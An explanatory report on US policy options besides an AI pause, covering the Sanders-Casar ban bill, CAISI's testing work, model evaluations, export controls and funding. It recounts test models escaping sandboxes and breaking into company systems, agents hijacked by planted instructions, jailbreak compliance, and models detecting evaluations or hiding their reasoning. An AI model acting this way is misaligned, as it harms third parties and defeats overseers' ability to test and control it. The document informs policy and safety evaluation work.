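# US policy options for advanced AI risk other than a pause: a standards institute, verification research, chip export controls and federal law

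## What would a pause on AI development be, and what are the alternatives?

A pause on AI development is a halt, by law or by agreement, to building AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill in support of the idea, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Other proposals would let development continue and try to make it safer, or at least easier to monitor. Four are often proposed in Washington: more money and authority for the government's AI standards institute, research into how to check what AI developers do, export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and a federal law for the companies that build the most powerful models.

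### Frontier models and the harms at issue

These policies concern a small class of systems called frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, such as those that run ChatGPT or Claude. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers have mostly defined them by compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. People measure compute in chips or in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. *The FRONTIER Act*, a House bill on developers' safety duties from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. California law uses the same number, and its text on the legal database Counsel Stack also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This matters because developers now use a lot of compute in those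 later stages.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need a little under four months.

Compute is a proxy for the capabilities people worry about. Nobody knows what a model can do until it has been built and tested, but a developer knows its compute budget before training starts. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and runs of this size cost so much that the threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. But training methods keep getting more efficient, so a capability that takes 10^26 operations today may take a fraction of that in a few years. A fixed threshold would then miss systems as dangerous as the ones Congress had in mind.

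The harms in question are narrower than the usual complaints about AI, such as lost jobs or deepfakes. Under the definition in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fit one of these descriptions:

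- The model gives help, not otherwise publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Loss of control was mostly a theoretical worry until the summer of 2026. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a machine learning company. It later acknowledged that they had got into four other services. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists similar disclosures from Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, and one of Meta's models hacked another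 company after a testing mistake. These break-ins were far less serious than what the bill means by a catastrophe, but Sanders' office cites them as the reason to act now.

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act joins a permanent ban to a temporary pause, and it's easy to run the two together.

The ban applies to superintelligence, which the sponsors defined when they introduced the bill on September 23 as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system about as good as a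 person at many tasks would meet the earlier definition but might not meet the later one.

The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, meaning AI trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It has no fixed end date, so its length would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and its staff wrote the rules. Afterwards, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and win final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies that broke the law could be forcibly dissolved, which the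 sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may have the widest reach. The bill lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them. The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceiving humans, and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) points out that the sponsors' press release describes current models as already able to automate research and hack into computers. If that description is right, the bill would outlaw models now on the market, not only larger future ones. Casar, however, has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

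In November Casar floated a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought it might draw some Republican support. A pause can also apply to physical infrastructure. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centers, which the Sanders office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* also presented as a pause on AI development.

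Companies sometimes stop work on their own, and news reports call that a pause too. In August 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened the security of its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the largest planned run stayed on hold afterward and that the new requirements had caused significant costs and delays. By November, OpenAI was describing such stops in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as part of how it paces its work, along with its decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

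A halt of this kind differs from a legal pause in who controls it. OpenAI chose when to stop, which work to stop and what evidence would let it start again. No law required this, and its rivals were free to continue. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It quoted past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and complained that none had taken "meaningful steps" to honor them. That complaint is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced its August halt two weeks earlier, though Sanders is plainly not asking for a two-week stop on terms the company set for itself.

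### Why people disagree about a pause

Supporters of a pause start from the developers' own admissions. Sanders argues that if the companies' leaders admit they don't fully understand their systems and are losing control of them, it is irresponsible to let them build stronger ones. Some people inside the companies agree. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who believes that would consider a delay far less harmful than an irreversible mistake.

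A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so even managers who would like to slow down have reason not to. A law that binds every domestic developer at once removes that disadvantage among them. Casar adds that no other industry gets to set safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

Opponents doubt that anyone could enforce such a law. Raus (2026) notes in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that no agreed technical, scientific or legal test exists for when a model has become superintelligent. A compute threshold is easier to apply, but inspectors still have to find the training run, and US inspectors have no right to look inside a data center in China.

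The most common objection concerns China. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told reporters that China was unlikely to follow if the United States stopped, and that giving up the lead would seriously harm the US economy and security. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who has testified to the Senate about AI, called a permanent and unilateral ban too broad but found parts of the bill defensible. Both remarks appear in RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), a heavily partisan piece. The sponsors respond that their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad. Casar acknowledges that some critics, including people in the industry, want an international agreement to come first.

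A pause would also mean giving up some of AI's benefits. Casar himself mentions medical breakthroughs, which is one reason he stresses that most AI work would continue. Raus worries more about cyberdefense, since American firms would stop improving the tools that defenders need while foreign developers kept going. He also considers the danger speculative and would rather enforce existing laws against hacking and fraud. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that takes the danger seriously, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting superintelligence but declined to endorse the ban, asking for "a more measured approach".

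Much of the disagreement over a pause depends on how much warning people expect. If dangerous abilities appear gradually and tests detect them, there is time to measure them, write rules and tighten those rules. If people could lose control of AI quickly, or if tests miss dangerous abilities, the evidence may arrive too late to act on. Opponents of a pause cite this uncertainty as a reason not to accept large, certain losses yet, while supporters cite it as a reason to stop until somebody knows more.

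### Four measures short of a pause

A better funded standards institute would help the government learn more about AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that tests AI models and develops standards for them. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. How much the government learns from this early access depends on whether it has staff who can run demanding evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

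Verification research develops technical and other ways to check whether AI developers, American or foreign, are keeping their commitments, which a one-time test of a model's capabilities can't show. One example is confirming that a training run stayed under an agreed size, ideally without exposing trade secrets. Any agreement with China would depend heavily on such methods. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill to let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on verification methods and shared testing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

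Export controls limit foreign developers' access to compute. The US government restricts which advanced chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China and some other countries. Of the four measures, only export controls already operate at scale as binding law. Under them, an American company can still train as large a model as it can afford.

A federal law would regulate the conduct of frontier developers. The leading candidate, the FRONTIER Act, would require them to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Whether any of these measures, alone or together, could substitute for a pause depends on what evidence they would produce.

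### How such measures become law

Two of the four options fall under the Department of Commerce. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, is a measurement and standards agency with little power to compel anyone. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls and can change them by rule, without a new act of Congress. On November 16, 2026, for instance, Commerce issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centers abroad.

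Congress funds a program in two steps. It first authorizes the program, which gives it a legal basis and usually a spending ceiling. It then appropriates the money in a separate law, normally year by year. An office authorized to receive $100 million may get $20 million, or nothing. Headlines about what a bill "provides" for AI safety often refer to the authorized ceiling.

Passing a standalone bill is slow, partly because several committees share jurisdiction over the subject. In June 2026 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The House Science Committee approved its share of the resulting bills in July, but Saxena reported that none of those had reached the House floor by mid-September.

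The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, is appealing because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members can attach measures that might never get a vote of their own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated chip export language for the fiscal 2027 version in November, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions. However, the NDAA authorizes spending without providing the money, so new export rules can become law through it, but funding to enforce them would have to come from an appropriations bill.

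Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, which they won in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Lau and colleagues put the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

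Those majorities can set the agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but they can't enact laws alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. President Donald Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

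## What does the US government's AI standards institute do?

CAISI works out how to test AI models, writes voluntary guidance for the companies that build them, and tests particular models. People often confuse these jobs, and sometimes mistake all of them for regulation.

### Methods, guidance and evaluations

Measurement science means working out how to test something so that the result can be trusted. To learn whether a chatbot makes it easier to build a biological weapon, for example, officials need to measure uplift, the difference between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it. This takes a comparison group and a realistic task. Grading the chatbot's answers to a list of questions isn't enough, because the same answers may be available in a library. NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a CAISI draft about how to run uplift studies. CAISI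 has also worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

Other parts of NIST do similar work. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades models on exclusive data. Fresh data is valuable because a model trained on the test questions may have memorized the answers.

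A voluntary standard describes good practice, but companies may ignore it. CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative is meant to make AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, secure and able to work together. Since the summer's break-ins, CAISI has also issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

CAISI's evaluations of particular models are the work that makes the news.

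None of these jobs is regulation, because CAISI can't order a company to do anything. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares CAISI to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and then sets national safety standards. CAISI can run similar tests on AI models, but it can't require a developer to change a model or keep it off the market.

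An evaluation may have little effect even on the government's own decisions. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline. It also reports that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision, and that the test results had little influence on it.

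### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it formed testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, complaining of regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the office's core work was still largely the same after the change, evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks.

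The institute's emphasis shifted when it was renamed CAISI. The Department of Commerce asked it to look for backdoors and other covert behavior in adversaries' AI, and to help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results.

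The office has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has filled in since.

NIST now calls CAISI the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. NIST still describes the office as industry's main contact in the government for testing. The office's published model evaluations use the older name.

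### How a testing agreement works

Developers that sign agreements with CAISI let it examine their models before public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so every major American frontier lab was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

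Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and those refusals would keep testers from seeing what the model could do. CAISI then runs its tests, in classified facilities if necessary. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The developer may fix what the testers found or release the model as it stands. CAISI can also test models after release.

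Outsiders see very little of this. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a web page describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the UK's AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately, but the public record doesn't show which.

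### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known public evaluation compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer (R1, a revision called R1-0528, and V3.1), with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST published the results on September 30, 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested the models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

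The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.

The security results were more lopsided. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while it works, such as an email, to get the agent to follow them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards, R1-0528 complied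 with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's answers also contained four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models' answers.

The results are more specific than Lutnick's claim that they prove "American AI dominates". "Twelve times as likely" is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often an agent misbehaved. The jailbreaking result matters most to businesses that build products on DeepSeek, and less for determined criminals, since anyone can download DeepSeek's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and train the safeguards away.

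The cost finding no longer held in April 2026, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper than its closest American match on five of seven benchmarks.

### How CAISI measures the gap with China

In between, CAISI had evaluated a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, and found it China's most capable at the time of its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The V4 report went further and put a number on China's lag. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. To get there, CAISI borrowed item response theory, a method for scoring school exams in which models are the students and benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

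p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than 90% of the time.

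DeepSeek's own figures made V4 look about as good as American models that were two months old. The disagreement is mostly about which tests to count:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
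| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 nearly keeps up on the first three, which are widely used public tests. It falls well behind on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, whose tasks CAISI describes as held out, meaning developers couldn't have trained on them. (V4's hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the challenges.) CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. These steps make its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's. Still, the eight-month figure depends on weighting all fields equally, and the gap would be much smaller if mathematics had most of the weight.

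### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in DIGITIMES's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. On July 23, CAISI and its British counterpart still released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, whose weights were due to be released within days.

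That assessment covered only hacking. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though the AI Action Plan had called for them. He asked for an explanation of the blocked reports by September 1. The office has largely stopped publishing test results for particular models, but it has released the uplift draft and the incident practices under the new name. AP's description in November of the office as having stopped publishing its research is therefore a little too broad.

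### The executive order of June 2, 2026

While CAISI was losing its ability to speak publicly, the White House was creating another way to review models through an executive order. Trump refused to sign a first draft in May, hours before the planned ceremony, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the final text as scaled back.

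The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up two things, one of which was a classified benchmarking process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The definition therefore depends on cyber ability and not on training compute, and a model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology would not qualify.

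The other was a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure who need time to fix their defenses. The 30-day period comes before that limited release, so the public release could come considerably later. By its own terms, the order can't be read to authorize any mandatory license or preclearance.

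The text does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still expected the process to build on CAISI's evaluations, because so much of the government's expertise is there. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that CAISI does have a role in the framework, but the details are hard to establish because the framework is secret. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final but withheld the document, the metrics and the start date. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

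Policy then moved toward company promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord that six AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, agreeing to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Trump called the approach self-policing. On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and set up minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's results on "institutional faith" alone.

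The White House has gained more control over CAISI. In October The Information reported that three of CAISI's senior officials would start reporting to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Cairncross lost that post the next month, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling it for now, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director*. Critics told AP that political officials might alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be right, and outsiders would find it hard to notice any interference because CAISI has published so few results.

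### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also has no direct regulatory powers, but it publishes results on named American models. It is better funded than CAISI and has closer links with other parts of its government, including the National Cyber Security Centre.

Its evaluation of GPT-5.5, which Digital Today summarized, had two parts. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a planted weakness. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest tasks on average, against 68.6% for Mythos, and it finished one reverse-engineering task in under 11 minutes that might take a human expert 12 hours. (CAISI got 71% for GPT-5.5 on its own hacking challenges, but the tasks were different, so the match means little.)

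In the other part, AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, to test whether a model could plan and carry out a long attack by itself. A range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert around 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. No model completed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which also used "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished in six and seven attempts out of ten. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Its safeguards did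 not stop it from trying. These figures are more useful than a label of "safe" or "dangerous" to anyone deciding how urgently to patch a network.

### What a test can't show

It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model succeeds at an attack one time in ten on average, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and a tester who stopped there might conclude that the model couldn't do it. Kimi K3 finished the range once in ten attempts, so with slightly worse luck it would have had no successes.

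Giving a model more attempts reduces the effect of chance on its score but does not make up for a weak test setup. The score also depends on the model's instructions, the tools it can use and how much text it is allowed to produce. CAISI suspects that these choices explain why its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. A criminal with more patience or better tools might get more out of a model than the government did.

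Success in a test can also overstate the danger. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path through the network that its designers built in. AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody has given it access.

Agents are even harder to grade. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely they act. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking.

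All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that detects a test could behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly at something its testers consider dangerous. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. One way to catch this is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. It also reports that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

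CAISI's agreements cover models after release, so its evaluators could in principle compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves for customers. To do that, they would need usage records, which the developers hold.

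## What would more money and legal authority change?

CAISI can't make a developer hand over usage records, and it would struggle to pay people to study them. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts this year's funding closer to $15 million because CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies upgrade their computer systems.

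### The proposed budgets

Two House texts would raise the amount Congress may spend on CAISI. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would authorize $100 million a year through 2029. The $20 million is double CAISI's appropriation but only a third more than CAISI has this year with the loan.

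Obernolte sponsored both. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that he called the $20 million "insufficient" when the House Science Committee took up H.R. 9363, and that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but warned against endangering the bill's progress.

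A House rule explains the caution. According to Transformer, the House Appropriations Committee sets a ceiling for each agency, and a bill can't authorize more than that. CAISI's ceiling is $20 million. The committee already decides how much money an office gets, and the rule also lets it limit what other committees can propose. Transformer's sources say the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which doesn't quite match Roll Call's account. The incoming Democratic majority could raise the ceiling or change the rule in January.

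Hardly anyone in this debate argues for keeping CAISI's funding at $10 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to AP.

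### How far ahead is Britain?

Supporters of a larger budget often point to the UK institute, but they disagree about how much bigger its budget is. AISI reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, and the annual report of DSIT, its parent department, gives the same headcount. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times CAISI's funding with the loan and 8.8 times its funding without it. Whether the loan is counted explains most of the difference between Transformer's figure of almost six times and AP's of about eight.

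The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, gives the highest ratio. In *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements from the Office of Senator Todd Young, it says AISI has ten times CAISI's money and ten times its staff. The money figure is somewhat too high. The staff figure is less certain, since Transformer puts AISI at only a little over three times CAISI's size. If AISI has 100 people, CAISI has about 10 by the trade group's ratio and about 30 by Transformer's.

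AISI also has priority access to computing worth over £1.5 billion, far more than its annual budget could buy. An American office with the same budget would need a separate source of computing, perhaps the Department of Energy's laboratories.

### What the money would buy

Neither House text divides the money between people and tests, so an estimate needs some assumptions. Suppose that:

- Secure facilities, management and standards work cost $4 million a year, whatever the size of the office.
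- Three quarters of the remaining money pays for staff, at $300,000 a person including benefits and equipment.
- The last quarter pays for major test campaigns, at $500,000 each for computing, contractors and human participants.

| Annual budget | Left after fixed costs | Staff | Major test campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $6 million | 15 | 3 |
| $15 million | $11 million | 27 or 28 | 5 or 6 |
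| $20 million | $16 million | 40 | 8 |
| $100 million | $96 million | 240 | 48 |

A campaign here is a large project, such as an uplift study, that takes about five people a year. Most of the 40-odd evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 were presumably much smaller. Fixed costs matter a lot when the budget is small. Without them, $10 million would pay for 25 people and five campaigns, and $20 million for twice as many.

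If eight developers, American and Chinese, each release two major models a year, and CAISI wants to test every model for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, it would need to run 48 campaigns a year. An office with $100 million could run them all. An office with $20 million could run eight and would have to choose which models to examine closely.

An office of a few dozen people couldn't grow to 240 in a year, though. AISI has built a technical staff of just over 100 since 2023. If Congress appropriated $100 million for the first year, CAISI would probably spend much of it on contractors or carry it over, which the Obernolte-Trahan draft would allow.

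### What a statute would and wouldn't do

CAISI exists because two administrations chose to have it, but no law sets out its duties, and a commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce Department to keep such an office, renamed again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The office would have to evaluate American and foreign models, offer developers voluntary testing agreements, and define within 180 days the "covered frontier systems" those agreements cover.

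The bill would also give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That would help CAISI, which the White House tends to overlook. When the White House started Gold Eagle in July, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

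In other respects the bill would leave CAISI about as weak as it is now. The June 16 text of the House bill gives the director no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the White House could again remove a director after four days. Publishing evaluations would be optional, so another order to stop publishing would be lawful. CAISI would have no power to make or enforce rules, and the whole section would expire after five years.

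Under the confidentiality clause, CAISI couldn't publish anything a developer shared with it unless the developer agreed, and neither federal nor state governments could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. This should make companies more willing to share. But read literally, the clause could prevent officials from restricting a dangerous model on the basis of what its developer had told CAISI.

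The Obernolte-Trahan draft has a similar clause but would make CAISI far more powerful. CAISI would license the private auditors who check frontier developers' risk controls, and could refer problems to the attorney general. It could also charge fees to those auditors and to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and spend the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. Fees would protect CAISI from a hostile Congress better than a higher ceiling would, but CAISI would then rely on the companies it examines for part of its funding. These powers would expire after three years.

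The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act focuses more on helping industry. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced it on February 26 with one more senator from each party. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the bill would write CAISI into law, have it develop voluntary standards and benchmarks, and create AI testing sites with the national laboratories. Much of the rest of the bill covers prize competitions and public datasets. The sponsors' summary gives no dollar figure for CAISI.

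MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* adds that the bill would make it easier to hire technical experts and require a review of federal rules that may hinder AI. The bill's supporters include the Alliance for Secure AI and a center within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which hold very different views on how dangerous AI is. A Senate committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, but it never became law.

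### The Mythos and Fable controls

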